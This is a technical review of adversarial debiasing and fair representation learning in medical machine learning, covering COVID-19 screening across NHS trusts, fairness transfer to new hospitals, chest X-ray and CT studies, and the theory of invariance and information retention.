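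The sensitive attribute was ethnicity, recorded in seven categories: white, South Asian, Black, Chinese, mixed, other and not stated. The adversary receives the predictor's score Ŷ and the true label Y, which makes equalized odds the target, as in the census experiment of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell. The adversary outputs one probability for each category, so the same design works for any number of groups.

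The researchers changed the predictor's loss to

L = L_P + L_P/L_A − αL_A,

where L_P is the predictor's loss on the task, L_A is the adversary's loss and α sets the strength of debiasing. The middle term is the new part. The researchers assumed that the adversary guesses well at the start, so that L_A is small and the ratio is large. The predictor can then lower its total loss quickly by making the adversary worse. As L_A rises and L_P falls, the ratio shrinks towards zero and leaves the ordinary adversarial loss.

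That assumption is doubtful here, because an adversary that receives only one score and one label can't distinguish seven ethnic groups well. If it used only how common each category was among the pre-pandemic Oxford patients, its average loss would be 0.69, and it probably can't get far below that. At that loss, the new term raises the weight on the predictor's own gradient from 1 to 1 + 1/L_A, or about 2.4. This extra weight does not shrink as L_P falls, so the correction may mostly add emphasis on accuracy.

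The researchers measured fairness across seven groups by taking the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates and, separately, of their false positive rates. Both standard deviations are zero under equalized odds. (The printed formula for the second divides by the number of infected patients instead of uninfected ones, but the reported values fit the correct version.) A standard deviation does not show which group is worse off, or whether it shrank because results got worse for the better-off groups. It also counts a group of 40 patients as much as one of 28,000.

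### Trained in Oxford, tested elsewhere

The training data, from Oxford University Hospitals, included 114,957 visits from before the pandemic, when no patient could have had COVID-19, and 701 first-wave visits by patients with a positive laboratory test. The researchers matched each infected patient with 20 uninfected ones of similar age to simulate a base rate of about 5 percent. They set the decision threshold to catch 90 percent of infected patients.

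They then tested the model on 72,223 admitted patients, 4,600 of them infected. The patients came from Oxford's second wave and three other NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England.

| Trust | Patients (infected) | Spread of true positive rates, without → with adversary | Spread of false positive rates, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 (2,012) | 0.0387 → 0.0224 | 0.0574 → 0.0539 |
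| Portsmouth | 37,896 (2,005) | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0361 → 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 (439) | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 (144) | 0.0964 → 0.0954 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 |

The adversary changed AUROC by 0.01 or less at every trust. It cut the spread of true positive rates by 42 percent in Oxford, which had supplied the training data, but by only 0.001, or 1 or 2 percent, at each of the outside trusts. The improvement in false positive rates transferred somewhat better, with the spread falling by about a quarter in Birmingham.

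The adversary also had few infected patients to learn from. Only 93 of the 701 had a recorded ethnicity other than white, including 25 Black and 22 South Asian patients. Another 128 were in the "not stated" category, which is not a social group, so equalising its error rates with everyone else's does little for fairness.

The differences between trusts were larger than the changes that debiasing produced. The false positive rate was about 18 percent in Bedfordshire but between 33 and 37 percent in Portsmouth, with the same models and thresholds. The researchers suggest setting a separate threshold at each site.

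### How much of the spread is noise

The paper gives no margin of error for the spreads. It reports a statistical test (p < 0.0001), but that test shows only that the two models' scores differ, not whether the gain in fairness could be due to chance.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that spreads of this kind are too large on average when groups are small. Each group's observed rate differs from its true rate by some sampling error, and these errors make the groups look less alike than they are. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the relationship is

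expected observed variance = true variance + average of σ²,

where σ is the standard error of each group's rate. The correction is to subtract the last term, which anyone can estimate from the group sizes.

Bedfordshire's test data included 36 Black patients and 13 of mixed ethnicity. At the trust's base rate of 12 percent, about four of the first group and two of the second would have been infected, and a true positive rate based on two patients can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. If the model detected 85 percent of infected patients in every ethnic group, and infection was equally common in all of them, sampling error alone would produce a spread of about 0.18 in Bedfordshire, 0.13 in Birmingham and Portsmouth, and 0.08 in Oxford. The reported spreads are all smaller than these, with or without the adversary, so they are compatible with no real difference between ethnic groups, and also with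 a large difference that the samples are too small to reveal.

Comparing two models on the same patients removes some of this noise, but the changes at the outside trusts were tiny. In Bedfordshire, the two models identified 84.7 and 85.4 percent of the 144 infected patients, a net difference of one person.

Resampling the data, the usual way to get a margin of error, does not solve the problem by itself because it adds a second layer of sampling noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true rates, so the true spread was zero. The ordinary 95 percent intervals never included zero, while intervals corrected for both layers of noise included it 99.7 percent of the time. On the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that an income classifier's true positive rate varied by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero variation.

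A second study from the Oxford team shows how much the results can vary. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, tested adversarial debiasing again at the same three outside trusts. This time, the training data included data from Oxford's second wave, and the researchers excluded patients whose ethnicity was unknown, mixed or "other".

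| Spread, without → with adversary | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates, first study | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0964 → 0.0954 |
| True positive rates, second study | 0.066 → 0.050 | 0.069 → 0.072 | 0.059 → under 0.001 |
| False positive rates, first study | 0.0361 → 0.0361 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 |
| False positive rates, second study | 0.028 → 0.014 | 0.052 → 0.039 | 0.039 → 0.045 |

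In Bedfordshire, the spread of true positive rates now fell almost to zero, but this is weak evidence because the two models' overall detection rates, 87.0 and 87.7 percent, again differed by about one patient. The most consistent result is the fall in Birmingham's false positive spread, which was 0.012 or 0.013 both times. Birmingham treated far more South Asian and Black patients than the other two outside trusts, and false positive rates are calculated from uninfected patients, who are much more numerous than infected ones. This is the best evidence in either study that some fairness carried over to a new site, but it is not independent confirmation because the test patients were largely the same.

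The second study also tested the method on another outcome, discharge from intensive care, using a public research database. Adversarial debiasing narrowed the spread of false positive rates across ethnic groups from 0.037 to 0.027 but widened the spread of true positive rates from 0.033 to 0.040. The method could be applied to a new outcome, as predicted in the first paper, but it brought the model closer to equalized odds on only one of the two measures.

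### The hospital as the sensitive attribute

The Oxford researchers also asked whether an adversary could make a model's error rates equal across hospitals. They combined the patients from all four trusts, trained on 150,304 and tested on another 37,577. The adversary now had to guess the trust from the model's score and the true label.

The spread of true positive rates across the trusts fell from 0.0200 to 0.0173, and the spread of false positive rates fell from 0.0529 to 0.0480. AUROC was 0.905 without the adversary and 0.902 with it. The fairness gains are small, and Bedfordshire contributed only 247 test patients, about 30 of them infected. In the second study, the adversary left the spread of true positive rates at 0.022 and cut the spread of false positive rates from 0.065 to 0.045.

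Neither experiment tested performance at a new hospital, because every trust in the test data had also supplied training data. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) added the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, but it also tested only on hospitals that had supplied training data. It reports that adversarial debiasing and a method based on reinforcement learning made outcomes significantly fairer between the British and Vietnamese sites while still detecting most infections.

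A more basic obstacle to transfer is that the Vietnamese hospital did not routinely record several of the British measurements on admission, including C-reactive protein, albumin and urea. The researchers had to cut the inputs to the 19 that the sites shared and train again. Developers could therefore reuse the training method in Vietnam, but a model already trained at Oxford on the full set of inputs would have needed estimates for the missing ones.

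### Why a fair model becomes unfair elsewhere

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a fairness gap should stay the same at a new site. The demographic parity gap carries over if each group has the same distribution of inputs at both sites. The equalized odds gap carries over if people with the same group and true label have the same distribution of inputs at both sites.

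For example, suppose the new hospital differs only in having more older patients, and they resemble the older patients at the first hospital. Both gaps stay the same. If the disease is more common among its older patients but looks the same in those who have it, the equalized odds gap stays the same, but the demographic parity gap may change. If the hospital also uses different cameras, both gaps may change.

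The researchers tested two medical models and found that several things had changed at once. The first model identified skin conditions from photographs and was trained on 12,024 cases from American clinics. At those clinics, the share of patients whose condition was among the model's top three guesses differed by only 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points, so a developer who had checked only the American data would have judged the model fair. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed.

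The second model predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The researchers trained it on 17,641 patients in the general units of a Boston hospital, then applied it to 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units, which served as the new site. After training, they adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. In the general units, this nearly equalised the error rates and reduced the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and widened the accuracy gap to 11.4 points.

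The reason seems to be that the pattern of unfairness differed between units. Patients aged 45 to 64 received worse predictions than other age groups in the general units but better ones in the cardiac units, so a correction based on the general units could increase unfairness in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues did not test an adversary here, but one trained on the general units would have enforced the same condition on the same patients, so it would not have protected against this problem either.

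Developers can also train one adversary to guess the patient's group and another to guess the site. According to Schrouff and colleagues, this kind of method produces a fair model at the new site if the condition causes the data, as a disease causes marks on the skin, and the only change is in how the condition shows up in the data. The method does not guarantee fairness when the mix of patients, the base rates and the equipment all change together, as they did in both cases they studied.

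### Which X-ray models stayed fair

A much larger experiment compared ways of choosing a model without data from the new site. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, one for each combination of four tasks, four sensitive attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. Three of the tasks were to recognise a condition, such as an enlarged heart, and the fourth was to recognise an X-ray with no abnormal finding. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

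The study measured the errors that would delay treatment, such as missing a disease or calling a sick patient healthy. In ordinary models, the gap in these errors between the youngest and oldest patients was as large as 30 points. Several fairness methods, including an adversary, closed such gaps on the Boston data with little loss of AUROC. But fairer models tended to be less evenly calibrated across groups, another case of the conflict between equalized odds and calibration.

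A model's accuracy in Boston was a good guide to its accuracy at the new hospitals, but its fairness in Boston was often a poor guide to its fairness there. The researchers calculated the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness at the new hospitals for 16 combinations of task and attribute. It ranged from 0.98, for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, to −0.50, for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. It was below 0.5 in eight combinations, including five where it was negative, and in those eight, choosing the fairest model in Boston gave little help elsewhere or made matters worse.

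The researchers split the gap at the new site into the original gap and the change in each group's error rate:

new gap = old gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2.

For one model trained in California, the rate at which it called sick patients healthy differed by only 0.1 points between men and women. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Debiasing on the Californian data could not have removed this gap, because it was almost absent there.

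The team then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only the Boston data, after discarding models whose overall AUROC was much lower than that of the best ordinary model. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's gap at the new site exceeded the smallest gap any of the models achieved there, and averaged this difference over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the sensitive attribute, as measured by a linear probe, worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

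Among the training methods, the domain-adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, with the patient's group in place of the domain, came closest to the best possible result at new sites. Its adversary receives the representation Z, whereas the COVID-19 adversary receives only the score and the label, so this result is not evidence that the COVID-19 model would do as well. Even when a representation hides the group, the result also depends on which form of invariance the adversary enforces when base rates change.

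The COVID-19 screening study is the best evidence that adversarial debiasing can help a finished model stay fair at new hospitals. The method had an advantage on average but fell short of the best available model. The reported p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the certainty, since they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each method, and more resamples would make them even smaller. Only the Boston and California collections record race, so the tests of fairness by race at a new site use a single outside dataset.

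### Evidence since 2025

Choosing the model that encodes the least demographic information assumes that this information affects the diagnosis. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) points out that researchers have little direct evidence for this assumption. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may encode a patient's sex or race without using it. In their data, models that encoded more tended to have larger gaps, but this pattern could have another cause, such as longer training.

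An experiment that changes the encoding itself is more informative. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used concept erasure to remove the demographic information that a linear probe could detect in three pretrained image models. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in missed diagnoses on chest X-rays, but it did not improve privacy, since it was no harder to work out which patients had been in the training data.

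*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) tested whether an adversary's benefit transfers between hospitals, using a vision-language model for chest X-rays. The researchers measured the average improvement in five fairness metrics over ordinary CLIP training. When they pretrained and fine-tuned the model on X-rays from the same Californian hospital, the improvement was 44 percent for race and 36 percent for gender. When they pretrained it on the Boston X-rays and fine-tuned it on a tenth of the labelled Californian ones, the improvement was 32 percent for both. FairCLIP, a rival method, achieved only a 14 percent improvement for race after the transfer. Most of the adversary's benefit therefore remained at the new hospital, but that hospital had to supply labelled images, which the COVID-19 trusts did not have to do.

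Other recent work is less encouraging. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a leading model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five international X-ray collections, with larger gaps than radiologists showed. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (2026), a framework for predicting hospital readmission improved demographic parity on the main test set but worsened it on a second dataset, and the researchers could not reproduce an earlier claim that the framework improved both accuracy and fairness. *Stride-Net* (2026), which proposes another adversarial method for chest X-rays, describes the results of fairness methods in this field as often inconsistent across datasets and sensitive attributes.

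Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data from the intended sites early, so developers can learn what differs before choosing a remedy. They also suggest running the model silently at a new hospital before it influences care, and monitoring its fairness afterwards. Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that the United States Food and Drug Administration does not require developers of clinical AI to test their models on data from outside institutions.

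## Chest X-rays, CT scans and census tables: what happens when group information is removed

Adversarial training can hide a person's group in two ways. Marginal invariance means that the representation Z has the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance means that Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label Y. Class-conditional invariance implies marginal invariance when the groups have equal base rates. If base rates differ, as they do for most diseases, a useful representation cannot have both.

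In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Aditya Parikh, Eike Petersen and colleagues derive what each kind of invariance guarantees and test the results on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They conclude that removing all demographic information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness.

### What each kind of invariance guarantees

If Z has the same distribution in every group and a classifier computes its prediction from Z alone, the classifier accepts the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. This is because it accepts some values of Z and rejects the others, and each value is equally common in every group.

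The proof for class-conditional invariance applies this argument once to each true label. Among people with a positive label, each value of Z is equally common in every group, so the classifier accepts the same share of them in every group, which means the true positive rates are equal. The same reasoning for people with a negative label gives equal false positive rates. The classifier therefore satisfies equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal across groups.

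The two kinds of invariance conflict for the same reason that the criteria they guarantee do. In the earlier example of two hundred applicants, the predictor with equal error rates accepted 45 percent of the blue group and 24 percent of the green group. An adversary could make these acceptance rates equal only by making the error rates differ.

Neither guarantee holds in reverse, because a classifier can satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds at its chosen threshold while the group can still be predicted from Z. A developer with one task and one threshold therefore does not need an invariant representation, and requiring one may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

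### The minimum cost of demographic parity

Demographic parity forces errors when base rates differ, and a short calculation gives the minimum. Let π be a group's base rate and q the share of the group that the model accepts. Let m be the share of the whole group that the model wrongly rejects and f the share that it wrongly accepts. The model accepts all the positives except the ones it misses, plus its false alarms, so q = π − m + f. The group's error rate is e = m + f, which is at least as large as the difference between f and m. Therefore

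e ≥ |q − π|.

Under demographic parity, q is the same in both groups. Adding the two groups' error rates gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

The last step holds because the distance from π₀ to π₁ through q is at least the direct distance. So in the example of two hundred applicants, no rule that satisfied parity could make fewer than 30 errors. The bound applies to any set of predictions, however good the model, but does not determine how the errors are divided between the groups.

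Marginal invariance also rules out calibration by group when base rates differ. A group's base rate is its average risk over the values of Z, weighted by how common each value is in that group. If each value of Z were equally common in both groups and corresponded to the same risk in both, the base rates would be equal.

### When base rates change

Suppose a disease becomes more common in one group after a model is finished, perhaps because doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria, while sick and healthy patients look the same as before. The model treats each kind of patient as it did before, so class-conditional invariance still holds, but marginal invariance fails because the group now contains a different mixture of sick and healthy people.

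In the same example, the rule achieved parity by accepting 35 applicants from each group, including every qualified green applicant and 19 percent of the unqualified ones. If the green group's base rate rises from 20 to 50 percent and these acceptance rates stay the same, the rule accepts 59 percent of the green group and still 35 percent of the blue group, a gap of 24 percentage points.

Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training models on data with equal base rates and testing them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The marginally invariant model's demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional model's equalized odds gap went from 0.05 to 0.03, although its demographic parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as it should when a larger share of one group is sick. This protection depends on the condition that Schrouff and colleagues identified for hospitals, that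 the sick patients in each group, and the healthy ones, still look as they did in the training data.

Class-conditional invariance can also remove useful information, because it is designed to preserve differences between groups only in the label used for training. Suppose that label is whether a patient is sick, and half of the sick men but only a fifth of the sick women have severe disease. To give sick men and sick women the same distribution of Z, the encoder has to represent some severe cases among men like mild cases among women. A doctor who used Z to decide how urgently to treat a patient would be misled.

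### Five tables and two X-ray tasks

The experiments used census records from the United States and the Netherlands, data on American communities, Taiwanese credit card customers and criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), and chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from California. The main method was a fair normalizing flow, a reversible network whose output distribution can be calculated exactly. Training can therefore match the groups' distributions directly, without an adversary.

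Parikh and colleagues did 1,800 training runs on the tables and 60 on the X-rays. They varied the strength of the method on both, and on the tables they also varied the difference in base rates. After training, they fitted independent probes, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks, to held-out data and reported the most successful one.

The table shows results after the researchers removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then marginal invariance, then class-conditional invariance.

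| Task and sensitive attribute | Difference in base rates | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, sex | 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census: high-level occupation, sex | 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities: violent crime, share of Black residents | 0.54 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
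| Taiwan: credit default, sex | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS: reoffending, race | 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays: fluid in the lungs, sex | 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays: enlarged heart, sex | 0.08 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

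The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data. Marginal invariance cut the demographic parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. The difference between men and women in the chance that a positive prediction was right also grew, from 27 to 63 percentage points.

AUROC fell by 0.01 on the X-rays, where the base rates were close, and by 0.18 or 0.19 on the two datasets with the largest base-rate differences. The bound explains only part of the loss. In the Dutch data at its natural proportions, the base rates differ by 0.30, but the two error rates under marginal invariance added up to 0.70. More than half of that total came from imperfect prediction or from useful information that the flow removed.

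Marginal invariance widened the equalized odds gap on four datasets but narrowed it on COMPAS and on both X-ray tasks. On the X-rays, using the method at half strength narrowed the gap further, to 0.02 for fluid in the lungs and 0.01 for an enlarged heart. After ordinary training, a probe identified the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.98, so the model had encoded far more about sex than the diagnosis needed. Removing some of that excess made error rates more equal, but enforcing full parity undid part of the gain.

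Class-conditional invariance narrowed the equalized odds gap on every task except the communities task, which had only 400 test cases, and AUROC never fell by more than 0.03. However, an appendix of individual runs lists gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for this method on Adult, compared with 0.08 in the main results. Other tables in the paper match the main results, so the appendix may show a different setting of the method. The X-ray results do not have this discrepancy and are more reliable.

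Calibration got worse under both kinds of invariance. For fluid in the lungs, the average predicted risk under ordinary training was correct for women and 1.3 percentage points too low for men. With marginal invariance, it was 6.9 points too high for women and 3.2 points too low for men. With class-conditional invariance, it was 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 points too low for men.

The choice of threshold can hide this. The researchers set thresholds that best separated positive from negative cases. With the more common threshold of 0.5, the equalized odds gap on Adult was only 0.06 under marginal invariance, compared with 0.39 for ordinary training, but only because the model trained for marginal invariance rarely predicted a high income for anyone.

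### Adversaries that left sex in the X-rays

Parikh and colleagues had first tried adversarial training on the X-rays. They used the gradient reversal method of Ganin and colleagues, which aims for marginal invariance, and a class-conditional version of it, with eight adversary strengths and five random starts. Neither method achieved the intended invariance, and probes still identified the patient's sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Elazar and Goldberg had a similar finding with tweets.

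Even so, some of these models had small fairness gaps. The equalized odds gap was about 0.03 to 0.04 with the marginal adversary and 0.07 to 0.08 with the class-conditional one, the opposite of what the proofs imply for a successful adversary. Both models still encoded sex, so invariance cannot have produced the small gaps. The researchers found that gaps sometimes shrank because diagnosis got worse. They also suspect that the benefits reported in earlier studies came from adversaries that failed to remove group information but mildly regularized the model.

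They then tried 51 settings of various methods on one X-ray task, with one random start each. The table shows some of the results for fluid in the lungs.

| Method | AUROC for sex, best probe | AUROC for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| LEACE | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Compression, with no fairness objective | 0.55–0.80 | 0.83 |
| Several adversaries at once | 0.52–0.77 | 0.81–0.83 |
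| Penalty on the distance between groups' distributions | 0.51–0.65 | 0.80–0.82 |
| Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser | 0.50–0.51 | 0.75–0.76 |
| Same output for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Nonlinear probes still recovered almost all of the group information after LEACE. Passing the representation through a small network trained only for the diagnosis hid patients' sex about as well as using several adversaries did. Only one setting with several adversaries met the researchers' criterion on test data, and it failed on separate development data. Every method that reduced the probe to near-chance performance also reduced diagnostic accuracy.

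### Why deterministic networks keep the information

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason for these failures. A deterministic network always computes the same Z from the same input X. After each layer, it applies an activation function to every number. Common activation functions, such as the logistic function, are one-to-one, meaning that different inputs give different outputs. If every layer is one-to-one, people with different records always have different Z. X could then in principle be recovered from Z, so Z contains everything that X reveals about the group A.

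In terms of entropy, H, the mutual information between X and A is

I(X; A) = H(X) + H(A) − H(X, A).

A one-to-one network only relabels the records. This changes none of the three terms, so I(Z; A) = I(X; A) at every layer.

For example, an adversary might push the two groups together until Z is 0.500 for every man and 0.501 for every woman. A probe that can only fit gentle curves would do little better than chance, but a decision tree that splits the data at 0.5005 would identify everyone's group correctly.

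The theorem has several exceptions.

- A layer can merge different inputs if its weights exactly cancel some direction, as the projections in concept erasure do. The proof ignores this case, which gradient descent is unlikely to reach by chance.
- ReLU, a very common activation function, turns every negative number into zero and so can also merge inputs. But when the data take only a limited number of values, the information about A changes in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to reduce by gradient descent.
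- Rounding Z to a few possible values makes people share the same Z.
- Adding random noise to Z lets people from different groups end up with the same value.

The theorem also concerns what Z contains in principle, and a real probe may fail to find it.

Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit records. They raised the strength of debiasing in steps from zero to the maximum. They then used AutoML, software that automatically searches many kinds of models and settings, to predict the group from each representation. The study took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits.

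The results mostly followed the theorem. At strong settings, AutoML's performance fell towards chance for the methods that added noise or rounded Z to binary values. It stayed well above chance at many or all settings for the other four, including an adversary trained by gradient reversal. Two methods used the same kind of penalty on differences between groups, and the one that also added noise hid the group much better. On COMPAS, the adversary gave the best balance of accuracy and demographic parity of all eight methods, but its representation still revealed ethnicity.

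The theorem cannot be the only explanation, because an adversarial network with ReLU also kept the information. A weak adversary, or one that lags behind the encoder, can produce the same result. Cerrato and colleagues add that a model can accept groups at equal rates just because its final layer is poor at the task. When the group and the label are related, a model that predicts the label badly also treats the groups more alike.

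The normalizing flow in the X-ray study hid more group information than the adversaries did, even though it is deterministic and reversible. The theorem doesn't apply to the original design because each group has its own flow, so Z depends on the group as well as on X. The developer therefore has to know each person's group when using the model, which adversarial debiasing doesn't require.

### When hiding the group can improve accuracy

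Hospitals usually care more about finding disease in every group than about equal rates. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) examined whether hiding the group can help find disease in every group. They divide an image into features caused by the disease and features caused by the patient's group. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if a model that already uses the lesion would predict no better by also using skin colour.

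Their main result follows in three steps.

1. An ideal ordinary model uses only features that help to predict the label. If the training data are unbiased, it ignores skin colour already, so an adversary has nothing to remove. Debiasing can have an effect only if the training data are biased.
2. If the test data are biased, skin colour helps to predict the labels there, and a model that cannot use it loses information. Debiasing is harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
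3. Debiasing therefore cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

Most fairness experiments split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so by this argument they cannot show that debiasing improves accuracy. But the argument assumes unlimited data and an ideal model. Real networks keep much more information than they need, as the X-ray models did with sex, so removing some of the excess might still help them generalize. Lower measured accuracy is also not always harmful. If doctors have mislabelled one group's images, a model that reproduces the mistakes scores better on a test set with the same mistakes than a model that avoids them.

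One study compared ordinary training, an adversarial method and a class-conditional method on chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the back of the eye. It covered 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute in 660 training runs. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, the adversarial method was never clearly more accurate than ordinary training for either group, and was often worse.

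They then damaged one group's training data by altering its images, removing some of its cases to change its base rate, or corrupting its labels. They left the test data undamaged. The adversary helped the affected group only when its images had been altered and the sensitive attribute was easy to read from them. It helped little when the groups differed in base rates or labels. When the attribute was hard to read, the adversary made both groups' results substantially worse.

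This pattern fits the X-ray results of Parikh and colleagues, in which sex was very easy to detect and hiding it reduced diagnostic performance only a little. Faint signs of group membership may be mixed up with signs of disease, so removing them also removes some of the information used for diagnosis. Before any debiasing, a developer could therefore train a probe to predict group membership from the raw images and use its accuracy to judge whether the method is likely to do harm.

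### Studies that report better results

Other studies report that models became fairer with little or no loss of accuracy. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) trained adversaries on CT scans, and *AdFair-CLIP* used one on chest X-rays. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) distorted training images instead, and *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) used a projection. The table compares how thoroughly each study checked for remaining group information and whether it covered unequal base rates.

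| Study | Check for remaining group information | Base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Fresh probes, linear only | Not varied |
| *AdFair-CLIP* | The published reviews and replies mention no fresh probe | Test set balanced across groups |
| Wang, Kuo and colleagues | Fresh probes on frozen features | Most findings were related to group, but the researchers did not vary this |
| Mogharabin and colleagues | A statistical measure of dependence | Not varied in the main experiments |

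Zheng and colleagues used a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled scans, to turn each CT scan into 1,408 numbers. They could not retrain this model, so they trained a small variational autoencoder on its output, which compresses each record into a noisy representation and then reconstructs the record from it. They also trained an adversary to predict sex and age from this representation. Because the representation is noisy, the theorem of Cerrato and colleagues does not apply. One round of training covered both attributes and two later tasks.

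The CT scans came from a lung cancer screening trial, with 10,299 patients for training and 2,199 for testing. Removing the group information lowered a newly trained linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.999 to 0.669 and raised its average error in predicting age from 2.7 to 4.2 years. The patients were all aged 55 to 74, so the probe may have done little better than guessing the average age for everyone. A nonlinear probe might recover more information, as one did from the X-rays after LEACE.

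The evidence on cancer prediction is weaker. Accuracy stayed at 98.6 percent for cancer within one year, but very few patients developed cancer, so a model that never predicted it would probably be about as accurate. AUROC, a more useful measure here, rose slightly. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.035 to 0.014. Several of the reported gaps are multiples of one ninth, such as 0.111, 0.333 and 0.555, which suggests they depend on about nine patients in the smaller group.

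Debiasing was most useful as protection against deliberate corruption of the training data. Zheng and colleagues considered an attacker who corrupts the cancer labels of one sex so that the model fails for that sex. As the share of corrupted labels for men grew, the gap in true positive rates between the sexes rose almost to 1 with the original representation but never exceeded 0.046 with the debiased one. The debiased representation contains little information about sex, so a model trained on it cannot easily learn to treat men and women differently.

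A peer reviewer of *AdFair-CLIP* asked whether the adversary would remove useful features if a diagnosis really was more common in one group. The researchers replied that it might, but that it also removed misleading ones. They considered the higher rate of enlarged hearts among Asian patients in their data a peculiarity of the dataset. If so, the association would not hold at other hospitals, and a model that ignored it should transfer better. But Jones and colleagues found little benefit from an adversary in that situation.

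The researchers also left age out, calling it highly relevant to diagnosis. Raising the adversary's weight above 0.3 reduced performance and either barely improved fairness or worsened it. This agrees with the X-ray result that removing some group information can work better than trying to remove all of it.

Wang, Kuo and colleagues rotated, slanted, shrank and warped 194,359 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using neither an adversary nor group labels. They reasoned that a model that cannot easily detect a patient's group will not use it as a shortcut. Networks trained to identify race from the distorted images had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, compared with 0.94 to 0.95 on the originals. Networks trained to find disease in distorted images also encoded less about race, age and sex.

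Averaged over ten findings, the difference in error rates fell from 5.5 to 5.2 points between racial groups, from 20.8 to 17.9 between age groups, and from 2.7 to 2.1 between the sexes. The margins of error are much larger than these changes. The difference between the sexes fell by the largest proportion, although the distortions hardly hid sex. It could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.992 without them. Better generalization may therefore explain the gains just as well as hiding the group does, as it did for RandAugment on photographs. Distortion worked about as well as adversarial training, and no method was best on every measure.

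*KINDER* extends the idea behind LEACE. It first converts Z into many cosine features with random frequencies, so that differences between groups in spread or shape also appear as differences in their averages. It then removes the directions along which those averages differ. This can find patterns that a linear eraser misses, such as Lechner and colleagues' two features that match in one group and differ in the other. The projection can run during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it.

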